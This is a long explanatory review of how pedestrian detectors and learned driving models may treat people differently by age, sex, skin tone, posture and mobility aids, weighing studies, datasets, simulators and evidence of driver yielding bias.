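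Labels based on appearance record how a person looks to a stranger. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026), an audit of image models, states that its race and gender labels do not represent how the people shown identify themselves, and uses them only to compare perceived groups. This is less of a limitation when testing a pedestrian detector, since the camera also captures only appearance. It matters more when someone uses the result to make a claim about women or Black people in general.

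Skin tone is also difficult to label because lighting changes how it looks. The annotators of FACET, the set of photographs Pathiraja and colleagues used, could therefore mark a range on the ten-step Monk scale instead of a single tone. BDD100k has only two skin tone categories, light and dark.

Most datasets do not label disability or religion. Li and colleagues say future datasets should cover both. An annotator can at best guess someone's religion from their clothes, but wheelchairs and white canes are often visible. If a test set does not label wheelchair users, a detector could miss all of them and researchers could not measure the gap.

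### What else differs between the groups?

Suppose a detector misses 5% of people nearby and 40% of people far away, regardless of age. If 20% of the adults in a test set are far away, the detector misses 12% of adults. If 60% of the children are far away, it misses 26% of children. The gap is 14 percentage points, though age made no difference at any distance. Distance is a confounder, a factor that affects the result and differs between the groups.

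Detection also depends on whether part of the body is hidden. In *Occlusion for Free*, the detector misses 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. The hidden pedestrians were also farther away on average, at 16.9 metres against 13.2, so the analysis repeats its main comparison within distance bands. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates people hidden by objects from people hidden by other pedestrians. A child half hidden by a parked car poses a different problem for a detector than an adult half hidden in a crowd.

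Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that posture also matters. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, detectors missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, and people with straight legs held together 6.8 points more often than others. If older people spend more time standing at the kerb, a detector could miss them more often because of their posture. Size could also have confounded these results, so the researchers repeated the analysis on people who appeared more than 110 pixels tall. Every gap stayed in the same direction, and the average gaps changed by less than 1.5 points.

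Light and clothing are harder to account for. In FACET, Pathiraja and colleagues found that lighter-skinned people had an advantage in well-lit photographs but little or none in dim ones. They had no images of the same person in different clothes, so they could not separate the effect of a dark coat from that of the person wearing it.

The usual remedy is to compare, for example, children and adults at the same distance, equally visible and in the same light. This splits the data into small groups. With three bands of distance, two levels of visibility and two of light, 591 children make 12 groups of about 49, and the margin of error for a 26% miss rate grows to 12 percentage points. A regression can adjust for all these factors at once, but it requires assumptions about how they combine.

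Researchers should not adjust for every difference between groups. Comparing children and adults who appear at the same height in pixels helps to find the cause of a detection gap, but it removes a real difference in height. To measure whether a car detects a child as reliably as an adult standing in the same place, researchers have to compare them at equal distance without adjusting for height.

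The distance at which a car needs to detect pedestrians depends on its speed. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* calculates that a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road needs to detect people at 22 metres. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high in Cityscapes, a set of German street images. At 100 km/h, US rules require detection from at least 50 metres, according to *Descriptor* (2026), which describes a driving dataset from the infrared-sensor maker Lynred. A one-metre-tall child 50 metres away is only 16.5 or 23.3 pixels high on the two sensors the paper considers, less than half of Li and colleagues' 50-pixel minimum.

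### Photographs, simulators and test tracks

Labelled street images show real people in real lighting, and testing a detector on thousands of them takes little effort. But they include only people a camera car happened to pass, and confounders are uncontrolled. They also can't show what a car would have done after failing to detect someone.

Researchers can remove some confounders by editing a photograph so that only one trait changes. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) does this with faces and asks a model questions such as which of two versions looks better educated. As a check, it also flips the photographs left to right. Flipping a photograph adds no information about education or salary, yet the model's answers changed for 9% of the images on education and 18% on salary. Without such a check, researchers could easily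 mistake this noise for bias.

Edits can also fail, or change more than intended. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used an image editor to turn women into men and men into women, and five annotators then filtered out unsuitable results. Both works edit portraits. In a street scene, an adult 70 pixels tall has a face perhaps ten pixels tall, so an editor would also have to change body, gait and clothes convincingly. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who designed tests of driving decisions for *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, note that it is hard to obtain real photographs of one street that differ only in the pedestrian.

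A simulator can create such scenes on demand. Pathiraja and colleagues filled a town in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with copies of one pedestrian at a time and varied the fog. Sex and skin tone made little difference, but the detector did worse on child-sized figures, except close to the car. The largest gap in recall between body sizes shrank from 9.5 points in clear air to 5.0 in the thickest fog, but fog generally made detection worse, so the smaller gap is not much of an improvement.

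CARLA offered only 50 pedestrian models, and Pathiraja and colleagues could compare just one for each skin-tone category. A difference in detection between two models might therefore come from their hair or shoes. CARLA's weather also has quirks, such as clouds that darken the sky but brighten the street. For *RESFL* (2025), which tests a method of training detectors fairly, researchers assigned each CARLA pedestrian a skin tone by eye, so even a simulated person's label depends on human judgement. They also trained the detector further on simulated images to adapt it to CARLA, so the detector they tested was not quite the one they would use on real photographs.

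In these experiments, the detector processes images but does not drive. In a closed-loop simulation, the car's software brakes and steers, and the simulator computes the outcome. This can show whether a late detection leads to a collision, but the result depends heavily on how the simulated people walk. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports collisions in 23.3% of runs with CARLA's standard pedestrians and 7.5% with more realistic ones. If simulated children walk less realistically than simulated adults, a difference in collisions may be due to the walking models rather than to detection.

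Closed-loop tests are also noisy and slow. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA's pedestrians move randomly even with a fixed random seed, and that one simulation of a few minutes took over two hours to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the collision rate from 7.5% to 9.5%, a researcher would need about 3,000 runs for each group. Neither work compares demographic groups.

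On a test track, engineers drive a real car towards a dummy that moves across its path. This tests the whole system, from the camera to the brakes, without relying on a simulator to imitate light or tyres accurately. But dummies don't capture the variety of real pedestrians, and if the car stops late, engineers can't tell why unless they can read its logs. Each run also takes time, so the samples are small. If a car stops for a child-sized dummy in ten runs out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, about the share of children that Faster RCNN missed.

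## Do pedestrian detectors miss some people more often?

Researchers have repeatedly found that pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults. They have found smaller and less consistent differences by sex and skin tone, and have collected very little data on disabled people. Nearly all the figures come from research models that anyone can download, most of them several years old, and not from carmakers' own detectors.

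### Skin tone in 2019

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, compared how well detectors work for lighter- and darker-skinned people in BDD100K, an American driving dataset. They sorted people by the Fitzpatrick scale, which predicts how easily skin burns, and counted types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. In a trial run, even the same annotator classified the same small figure differently at different times, so the researchers kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, roughly 60 by 170. Their main test set contained 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

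They reported average precision, which reflects both misses and false alarms. To compute it, researchers lower the confidence threshold step by step and record the share of people found and the share of boxes that are correct. They then average the second share over the whole range of the first. A detector that finds everyone without a false alarm scores 100%.

Wilson and colleagues applied both the usual rule, which requires the predicted and true boxes to overlap by 50%, and a stricter one, which requires 75%. If an adult's box is 40 pixels wide, a predicted box 6 pixels too far to the left fails the stricter rule, but one 13 pixels off still passes the usual rule. The table gives the average scores of eight models, four versions each of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, all previously trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

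| People tested | Overlap required | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 50% | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| Main test set | 75% | 67.1% | 55.9% |
| Main test set, nobody partly hidden | 50% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Main test set, nobody partly hidden | 75% | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Larger set | 50% | 90.7% | 93.2% |
| Larger set | 75% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| Larger set, nobody partly hidden | 50% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
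| Larger set, nobody partly hidden | 75% | 68.6% | 65.1% |

In the main test set, the gap is 11 points under the strict rule and less than one point under the usual rule. The models detected both groups about equally well but placed the boxes around darker-skinned people less precisely. That matters less for braking than failing to detect them would, although a badly placed box can make the distance estimate wrong.

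Part of the strict gap may come from what people were carrying rather than their skin tone. Boxes in BDD100K often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while boxes in COCO usually do not, so a model trained on COCO may fail the strict rule for anyone carrying one. If the 100 darker-skinned people were carrying more of these items, that would account for some of the gap. When the researchers trained one of the models on BDD100K instead, its gap fell from 9.5 points to 6.3.

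A bigger worry is that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that a score based on 100 people is only accurate to within 17 points, and that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. All eight models had a higher overall score for lighter-skinned people, but all were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so their agreement doesn't rule out an unlucky sample.

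The larger set is a better test. It consists of BDD100K's training images, which the COCO models had never processed, and contains 789 darker-skinned people instead of 100. On this set, the gap under the strict rule disappears, and under the usual rule the models did slightly better on darker-skinned people. When partly hidden people are excluded, a gap of 3.5 points returns under the strict rule. The appendix reports these results and suggests that the original gap may have been a sampling error, or that the two sets of images differ in some important way. The main text, however, states that the effect persists on the larger set.

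The researchers also concluded that time of day did not explain the gap. For the model trained on BDD100K, the strict gap was 5.5 points by day. It reversed at night, when the model scored 53.2% for darker-skinned people and 41.7% for lighter-skinned people, but the night images contained only 15 darker-skinned people.

These models are not used to drive cars, and Wilson and colleagues describe them as building blocks of research-grade detection. A company's detector will have different training data and often works alongside other sensors, so its gap could be larger, smaller or reversed. Li and colleagues also object that the study used only one dataset.

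Khoshkdahan and colleagues incorrectly cite the study as finding 2.8% lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light. The 2.8 points are the BDD100K model's overall gap for day and night together. In the dark, that model did better on darker-skinned people.

### Children and 33 older detectors

A few months later, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared miss rates by age and sex. Brandão took the published results of 33 detection methods on the INRIA Person Dataset, which contains photographs of people in streets and other urban places. He labelled each person as a child or an adult and as male or female. Most of the methods relied on features designed by hand, such as the directions of edges in the image. Only two were deep neural networks, the type of model that dominates detection today.

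Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including the 24 most accurate. The average gap was 4 percentage points, or 7 among the 24 most accurate. (These appear in the paper as "0.04 percentage points" and 0.07, but they are differences between rates on a scale from 0 to 1.) The miss rate for children was on average 1.3 times the rate for adults, and 1.4 times among the 24 most accurate. Twenty-four of the 33 methods missed women more often than men, but the average difference was only 1 percentage point and not statistically significant.

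Only 7% of the 589 boxes in the test set, about 41, contained children. Brandão's significance test treated each detection method as one observation, so it measured whether the age gap was consistent across methods. It could not show whether the gap would hold for other children. If those 41 happened to be unusually hard to detect, all the methods would have done poorly on the same pictures.

Training data may affect how often detectors miss children. Six methods whose developers had used both the INRIA and Caltech datasets had a miss rate 10 percentage points higher for children than for adults. For two other methods, trained on an extended version of INRIA, the rate was 8 points lower for children. But two methods are too few to settle the question, and the groups also differed in design.

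Brandão points out that choosing a detector can mean trading one group's safety against another's. The best method in his comparison missed children 1.83 times as often as adults. It still found more children than the next-best method, so a company that picked the next-best method for its smaller gap between children and adults would have protected children less.

### Eight detectors and 20,115 people

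Li and colleagues, whose study also appeared as *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (2023), used images of far more people. They ran eight detectors on 8,311 images. Four are general models that also find cars and traffic lights, and four specialise in pedestrians. The table shows their miss rates.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Men | Women | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
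| *General* | | | | | | |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 9.8% | 10.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 10.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| *Specialised* | | | | | | |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 30.9% | 32.9% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 33.5% | 35.3% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
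| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 29.8% | 31.0% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| **Average** | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.3% | 21.5% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. Each detector also missed children more often in each of the four datasets, and the difference was significant in 30 of these 32 comparisons.

The averages are a poor guide to what a car might do, because the specialised detectors missed at least a third of adults, too many for any company to use them. Their training may explain this. The copies of ALFNet, CSP and MGAN that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested were trained on CityPersons, a set of daytime images. If Li's copies were too, they had not been trained on night scenes or American streets. Faster RCNN and Cascade RCNN are a better guide, and they found about 95% of adults but only about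 74% of children.

The average miss rate rose from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night for adults, and from 41.3% to 63.2% for children, so the gap between them widened from 22.5 to 25.5 percentage points. Pooling day and night images understates the gap, at 20.1 points, because a smaller share of the children appeared in night images, where detection is harder. The miss rates imply that only 71 of the 591 children, or 12%, appeared in night images, compared with about 26% of adults.

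The detectors missed men and women almost equally often by day, at 17.2% and 17.3%, but at night they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women. All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, and the difference was significant for six. Women are shorter on average and so fill fewer pixels, but this cannot fully explain the gap, because it is equally true by day. Low contrast may contribute. When Li and colleagues sorted the images into three levels of contrast, the gap widened as contrast fell. They did not label clothing, so they could not check whether women's clothes blended into the background more.

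The comparison by sex also leaves out many of the people who were hardest to detect. The annotators labelled sex for about 4,000 fewer people than age, and every detector's miss rate for adults is higher than its rate for either men or women. If everyone with a sex label also had an age label, Faster RCNN missed 4% of the people with both labels and about 13% of those with only an age label. Any difference between men and women among those with only an age label would not show up in the results.

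Li and colleagues also checked whether imbalanced data could explain the age gap, but they varied the make-up of the test set, not the detectors' training data. Their check therefore shows whether the measured gap depends on the mix of people in the test, but not whether the detectors miss children because they trained on too few of them.

### The skin-tone result that disappeared

The first version of the study, from August 2023, reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.5 points more often than lighter-skinned people, and news coverage repeated the figure. In later versions, detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by an average of 0.4 points.

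The original figure came almost entirely from two of the eight detectors. YOLOX had a gap of about 31 points and RetinaNet one of about 28, which together contribute 7.4 points to an average over eight. The two versions' results for dry weather show what changed:

| Detector (dry weather) | Lighter-skinned, first version | Darker-skinned, first version | Lighter-skinned, later version | Darker-skinned, later version |
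|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Faster RCNN | 4.7% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| CSP | 52.9% | 57.1% | 53.1% | 57.0% |

In the revision, the miss rates of YOLOX and RetinaNet for darker-skinned people fell to about a ninth of their earlier values, while the other six detectors' results by skin tone hardly changed. Results for other groups also changed, with YOLOX's miss rate for adults in dry weather dropping from 28.3% to 10.5%.

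The later text of Li and colleagues does not mention the change. Two detectors of different design originally missed almost exactly the same share of darker-skinned people, about a third, but few lighter-skinned people. That would fit a processing error, such as a batch of images on which neither detector had run properly. This is only a guess, and a change in the model files could also have played a part.

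Because YOLOX and RetinaNet are both one-stage detectors, which locate and classify objects in a single pass, the researchers warned in the first version that such detectors discriminated against darker-skinned people in particular. The revised figures do not support that warning. Three of the eight detectors have a statistically significant gap by skin tone, and all three (RetinaNet, Faster RCNN and Cascade RCNN) missed lighter-skinned people more often. The introduction to the revised version still lists skin tone among the characteristics for which detectors show significant bias.

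### Posture and hidden legs

The more recent study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, from September 2025, includes almost ten times as many people, but it compares postures instead of personal characteristics. Its 34,720 images come from 31 European cities. Annotators had already marked 17 points on each body, such as the ankles, elbows and eyes, and noted whether each point was visible. The researchers used these annotations to sort people by posture automatically. For example, they counted a person's legs as straight and together unless a knee was bent by more than 12 degrees or the legs were spread apart.

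They tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, a general model released in 2025. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of people on average. There were gaps for people standing with their legs together and people seen from the side, and the detectors also missed people with straight arms 4.9 percentage points more often than people with a bent elbow, who might be holding a phone or pushing a cart. Straight-armed people outnumber the others by three to one in these images. If the detectors' training data had a similar mix, a shortage of examples cannot explain the higher miss rate for people with straight arms.

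Hidden body parts made a bigger difference. People with a hidden ankle, knee or hip had miss rates 21.1 percentage points higher on average than people with that joint visible. The difference was 12.2 points for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 points for eyes, ears and noses. These effects overlap, because a parked car that hides someone's ankles often hides their knees as well. A body part also counted as hidden if the person's own body covered it, such as the far arm of someone seen from the side.

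Some detectors missed far more people than others, especially when the left ankle was hidden. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% of all pedestrians, and a hidden left ankle raised its miss rate by 6.4 percentage points. YOLOv12-X, the larger of the two general YOLOv12 models, missed 18.9%, and a hidden left ankle raised its miss rate by 32.9 points. YOLOv12-X is the newer model, so newer models are not necessarily better at finding people behind cars.

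Further training on pedestrians from CityPersons made the smaller model, YOLOv12-S, less unequal in one respect, as the effect of a hidden left ankle fell from 32.7 points to 20.9. However, its overall miss rate at the same threshold rose from 19.8% to 22.9%.

None of this shows that detectors miss one age group or sex more often than another, because the researchers did not record the pedestrians' age or sex.

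### Newer models and other sensors

Published miss rates by age or sex are hard to find for detectors as recent as YOLOv12. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested include Faster RCNN, from 2015, and YOLOX, the newest, from 2021. Their figures, like those of the two studies from 2019, are best read as evidence of weaknesses in past detectors. A current model may have a larger or smaller gap in miss rates.

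Thermal cameras record heat, so they depend much less on street lighting than ordinary cameras, and skin tone should have little effect on what they record. But children still appear smaller than adults in thermal images. *Descriptor* reports that more than 35% of the labelled people in the thermal test images it examined were 29 pixels tall or smaller, and calls small objects a continuing challenge for detection. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) presents a thermal detector designed for young pedestrians. It notes that traditional datasets have no age labels and often contain few young people in varied conditions, which makes it difficult to compare children with adults.

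There is even less evidence on lidar, which none of the four studies discussed so far used. In 2019 Brandão warned that lidar data could be skewed too and called for further research. Lidar works in the dark, so it might well reduce the gap between men and women at night. But children are smaller than adults and reflect fewer laser pulses at the same distance, so some age gap could remain.

### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

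Researchers have published very little on how often a car's detector misses people who use mobility aids, mainly because the data lack the necessary labels. Widely used driving datasets such as KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset do not distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from those without (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026, *PMMA*).

Several groups have built datasets of their own, mostly for other purposes:

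- A set of about 17,000 images shows people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but only indoors, in places such as hospitals, according to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), which is itself about detecting people at traffic lights.
- BGVP has labels for older people, wheelchair users and children. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a project on traffic signals that adapt to the people crossing, describes it as the only public dataset it knows of with all three.
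- X-World is a simulated environment from 2021 that includes wheelchairs and canes. Liu and colleagues consider it useful for controlled experiments but less varied than real streets.
- A set of 467 photographs by Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, distinguishes types of wheelchair so that vehicles can accommodate them. Models did well on clear images but worse on heavily blurred ones.

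The most detailed results come from Liu and colleagues, who filmed volunteers using three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes in a car park at Polytechnique Montréal and labelled more than 28,000 images. They then trained seven detectors to find people and sort them into nine categories. The table gives average precision under the 50% overlap rule for the three detectors that did best overall.

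| Category | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without a mobility aid | 66.2% | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Cane user | 16.2% | 16.6% | 26.0% |
| Walker user, walking | 46.9% | 71.6% | 33.1% |
| Walker user, resting | 79.5% | 77.7% | 73.1% |
| Person alone in a wheelchair | 88.9% | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| Person in a wheelchair that someone is pushing | 97.6% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 39.5% | 61.3% | 55.8% |

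A detector gets credit only if it picks the right category, and the detectors often labelled cane users as pedestrians without an aid, probably because a cane is so thin. YOLOX's score therefore doesn't show that it misses five out of six cane users. A car would still brake for someone labelled "pedestrian", though it might expect that person to walk faster than they do. The low scores for people without an aid are partly due to the opposite mistake, labelling them as cane users.

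The high scores for wheelchair users are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how well a car would detect them. The detectors had trained on footage from the same day and place as the test, and probably of the same few wheelchairs. The camera was on a pole 4 metres high, so it could see over obstacles that would block a car's view. The volunteers were graduate students who did not normally use mobility aids, and none of the nine categories covers someone who travels backwards, like Treviranus's friend Adam. The results show that a detector can learn to recognise wheelchair users from enough examples, but not how it performs without such training, which matters more for a car whose developers never collected any examples.

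### Where the findings agree and conflict

The evidence is most consistent for children. Brandão, and separately Li and colleagues, found that detectors missed children more often than adults, and the two studies used different photographs and mostly different kinds of detector. Pathiraja and colleagues found the same for child-sized figures in CARLA simulations, except close to the car.

In both studies of photographs, the most accurate detectors also had the largest relative gap between children and adults. Brandão's best method missed children 1.83 times as often as adults, compared with 1.3 times for the average method. In Li's results, the ratio was between 1.3 and 1.5 for the four specialised detectors, which missed the most people, and about 5 for Faster RCNN and Cascade RCNN, which missed the fewest. A plausible reason is that better detectors first stop missing large, clearly visible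 people, so small figures make up more of the remaining misses.

Li and colleagues argue that accuracy and fairness can improve together, because detectors missed fewer people by day and the gap in miss rates between children and adults was smaller then. The gap was smaller in percentage points, but children were 2.2 times as likely as adults to be missed by day, compared with 1.7 times at night. Daylight lowered the miss rate for both groups, but proportionally more for adults.

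Both studies put all adults into one group, so their results can't show whether a detector misses 80-year-olds more often than 40-year-olds.

The overall differences between the sexes are small, about 1 point in both studies. The gap is larger at night, but that finding comes mainly from EuroCity-Night, and Brandão did not compare day with night. Researchers would need to find the larger gap again in other cities before treating it as a general weakness of detectors.

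The results for skin tone appear to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from Wilson and colleagues' larger set. On this set, both studies found that general detectors did slightly better on darker-skinned people under the 50% overlap rule. The well-known gap from 2019 appears only under the stricter rule, and mainly in the small test set. Both studies tested detectors on the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had collected their data separately. Pathiraja and colleagues used other photographs, and the direction of their results changed depending on which photographs they included.

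There is no reliable evidence of a general gap by skin tone in either direction, but researchers have barely tested the conditions in which a gap seems most likely. Annotators can judge skin tone only when a person is large in the image and reasonably well lit. Judging from Li's miss rates, only 119 of the darker-skinned people appeared at night. Annotators would probably not have labeled the skin tone of a darker-skinned person far away on an unlit road, so neither study would have counted that person.

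## Can a car learn unequal treatment from people?

A driving model that learns by copying people may also copy how they treat pedestrians, and several American studies suggest that human drivers stop less readily for Black pedestrians. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a driving model has learned to do the same. The closest evidence is that general-purpose models sometimes change their answer about whether a car should stop when only the description of the pedestrian changes.

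### Do drivers stop less often for Black pedestrians?

*Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014) describes an experiment at a marked crossing without traffic lights in downtown Portland, Oregon. In autumn 2013, three Black men and three White men took turns waiting to cross. All six were in their twenties, had similar builds and wore identical grey shirts and khaki trousers. Over 88 crossings, the Black men waited 9.8 seconds on average, 32% longer than the White men, who waited 7.4. On average, two cars passed before a driver stopped for a Black man, compared with one car for a White man.

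The difference came mostly from the later cars. The first car stopped in 49% of the Black men's crossings and 56% of the White men's, a difference that could easily be chance. But the Black men had to let two or more cars pass in 45% of their crossings, compared with 22% for the White men. Goddard and colleagues suggest that some drivers may have copied the car in front. The men stayed on the kerb, and Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the road, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than obedience to the law.

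The difference in waiting time is statistically significant if each crossing counts as a separate observation. But there were only six pedestrians, and they may have differed in ways other than race, such as how confidently they looked at drivers. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if each of the Black men had waited longer on average than each of the White men, that result would have a 1 in 20 chance of arising if race made no difference.

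The same researchers ran a larger experiment at another Portland junction, before and after the city painted a crosswalk there. *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) covers 319 crossings before the change and 409 after it, by Black and White men and women. Before the change, a car stopped in only 19% of crossings, and race made no significant difference. Afterwards, a car stopped in 97%, and Black pedestrians waited about 8.5 seconds on average and White pedestrians about 8.3, so the earlier 32% difference did not reappear.

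Kahn and colleagues found other differences at the painted crossing. The first car stopped for 59% of White and 49% of Black pedestrians, a difference that was only just significant. The earlier experiment had found the reverse, a significant difference in waiting time but not in what the first car did. The clearest difference was in how often drivers stopped beyond the stop line, which the city had painted about 10 feet before the junction. They did so in 71% of crossings by Black men, compared with 48% for White men and 45% for White women. The figure for Black women was 67%, but it comes from a single person because the others dropped out.

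Experiments in Las Vegas are harder to interpret. For *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017), one Black woman and one White woman crossed at two places. In the high-income neighbourhood, drivers were less likely to stop for the White woman while she waited at the kerb, but more likely to drive through the crossing while the Black woman was in the road. They drove through during 20.6% of the Black woman's crossings and 2.9% of the White woman's, according to Insurance Journal's *Black Pedestrians at Higher Risk Than Whites at Crosswalks* (2017). Those percentages match 7 of 34 crossings and 1 of 34. In the low-income neighbourhood, race made no significant difference. Denning, in *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities*, objects that crashes involving minority pedestrians are concentrated in low-income areas, where the experiment found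 no bias. The experiment also used only one woman of each race, so it cannot separate the effect of race from the effects of other differences between them.

A second Las Vegas experiment used a man and a woman of each race and recorded 461 cars. In *Estimated Car Cost as a Predictor of Driver Yielding Behaviors for Pedestrians*, Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues (2020) found that 25% of cars yielded to the Black pedestrians and 31% to the White ones. Part of this gap may reflect the street, because drivers yielded more at one crossing than at the other, and a camera battery failed in the heat, leaving no footage of the Black man at one of them. After adjusting for the street, the pedestrian's sex and the price of the car, Coughenour and colleagues estimated that the odds of yielding were 1.06 times as high for the Black pedestrians as for the White ones. The 95% confidence interval ran from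 0.62 to 1.80, so a sizeable bias in either direction is still possible.

The largest study filmed ordinary pedestrians instead of staging crossings. In *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, Haddad, Podnar and colleagues analysed 2,767 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at two junctions in Austin, Texas, in 2024. Drivers failed to yield to 12.5% of people with light skin, 16.2% with medium skin and 16.9% with dark skin (about 32 of 189). After adjusting for factors including age, sex, time of day and whether the person was crossing legally, Haddad and colleagues estimate that drivers were 22% more likely to fail to yield to people with medium or dark skin than to people with light skin. This estimate is also only just statistically significant.

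Skin tone was not the strongest influence in Austin. Drivers were 85% more likely to fail to yield to people who looked over 40 than to younger people, and more than twice as likely to fail to yield to people with visible signs of homelessness, such as several bags or a shopping cart. The footage shows many people, so a few individuals' mannerisms cannot explain the results, though they might in the staged experiments. However, the researchers could not control what people wore or how fast they walked.

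Haddad and colleagues cite the 2020 Las Vegas experiment as evidence that drivers yield less to Black pedestrians, although the experiment's adjusted result shows no such effect. Most of the raw differences point that way, but they vary widely in size. The 32% figure comes from six men at one crossing, so it is not a reliable general rate for American drivers, let alone drivers elsewhere.

### How a driving model could copy the pattern

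Imitation learning does not require anyone to enter a pedestrian's race or age. Each training example pairs a sensor recording, $s$, with what the human driver did next, $a$. In a simple version, training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to make the drivers' actual choices as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model assigns to action $a$ in situation $s$. If drivers stopped in 59% of scenes of a certain kind, the model scores best by assigning stopping a probability of 59% in those scenes. It can improve its score by using anything in the recording that helps predict what the driver did, whether or not it is a good reason to stop. If drivers stopped less often for people with dark skin, and skin is visible in the images, this can include skin color.

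The car may then exaggerate the drivers' bias or remove it. Suppose a model learns how often the first car stopped at the painted crossing in Portland, 59% of the time for White pedestrians and 49% for Black pedestrians. If the car always takes the more probable action, it will stop for every White pedestrian and for no Black pedestrian in otherwise identical scenes. If the model instead learns the Austin rates, about 88% for people with light skin and 83% for people with dark skin, the car will stop for everyone, because stopping is the more probable action for both groups.

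Real driving models usually produce a path rather than a decision to stop or go, so they could also copy drivers' subtler habits, such as stopping closer to Black pedestrians.

This can happen only if the drivers in the recordings treat people unequally. Ordinary motorists in Portland may do so, but a company that records its own trained drivers might capture less of this behaviour. Developers can also discard recordings in which the driver should have stopped but didn't. That would remove the most obvious examples, though it might leave small differences in braking or stopping distance.

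The model's input must also contain the characteristic or a proxy for it. An end-to-end model that takes in camera images receives pictures of people's skin, clothes and shopping carts. In a modular system, the planner may receive only each person's position, speed and bounding box. Such a planner cannot respond to skin tone, but it could respond to the height of the box and so treat children differently from adults.

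Even then, the pattern may be too weak for the model to learn. By the training formula above, a model that takes account of whether a pedestrian in Austin has light skin has an average error only about a quarter of 1% lower than one that predicts the same chance of yielding for everyone there. A large network trained on millions of encounters could learn such a small difference, but regularisation might suppress it. The signs of homelessness in Austin had a much larger effect on drivers, although few pedestrians showed them.

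Later stages of development can also remove what the model has copied. A developer might add a fixed rule that the car stops for anyone waiting at a crossing, or continue training in a simulator that penalises failures to yield. Such a rule might not cover every situation where yielding is a matter of courtesy, the kind of yielding the Portland experiments measured.

A model can also reproduce unequal treatment without any information about who is crossing. Suppose drivers yield less on wide, fast roads, and a city's Black residents have to cross such roads more often. A model that copies drivers' behaviour on each type of road will make those residents wait longer overall, even if it treats everyone on the same road alike. If Goddard and colleagues are right that drivers copied the car in front, an AV could also learn to do this, and would then lengthen a Black pedestrian's wait whenever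 the human driver ahead had failed to stop.

Researchers could check the recordings for unequal treatment before testing any model. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes pedestrian data with labels for age group and gender. With these labels, researchers could compare how often the recorded drivers stopped for children and adults, or for men and women, in similar situations. Even if the drivers treated these groups differently, a model trained on the recordings might not copy them. To find out whether it would, researchers could train one copy of a model on recordings with a known difference in yielding and another on recordings without one, then compare the two copies on matched scenes.

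### Learning how pedestrians move

Driving models also learn from how pedestrians move in the recordings, and use this to forecast where people will go. *Reasoning and Mitigating AI Biases in Connected Vehicle Infrastructure Pedestrian Systems* argues that forecasts will be less accurate for children and older people, because there is less data on them and they move differently from most pedestrians. Older people walk more slowly on average, and children are more likely to move unpredictably.

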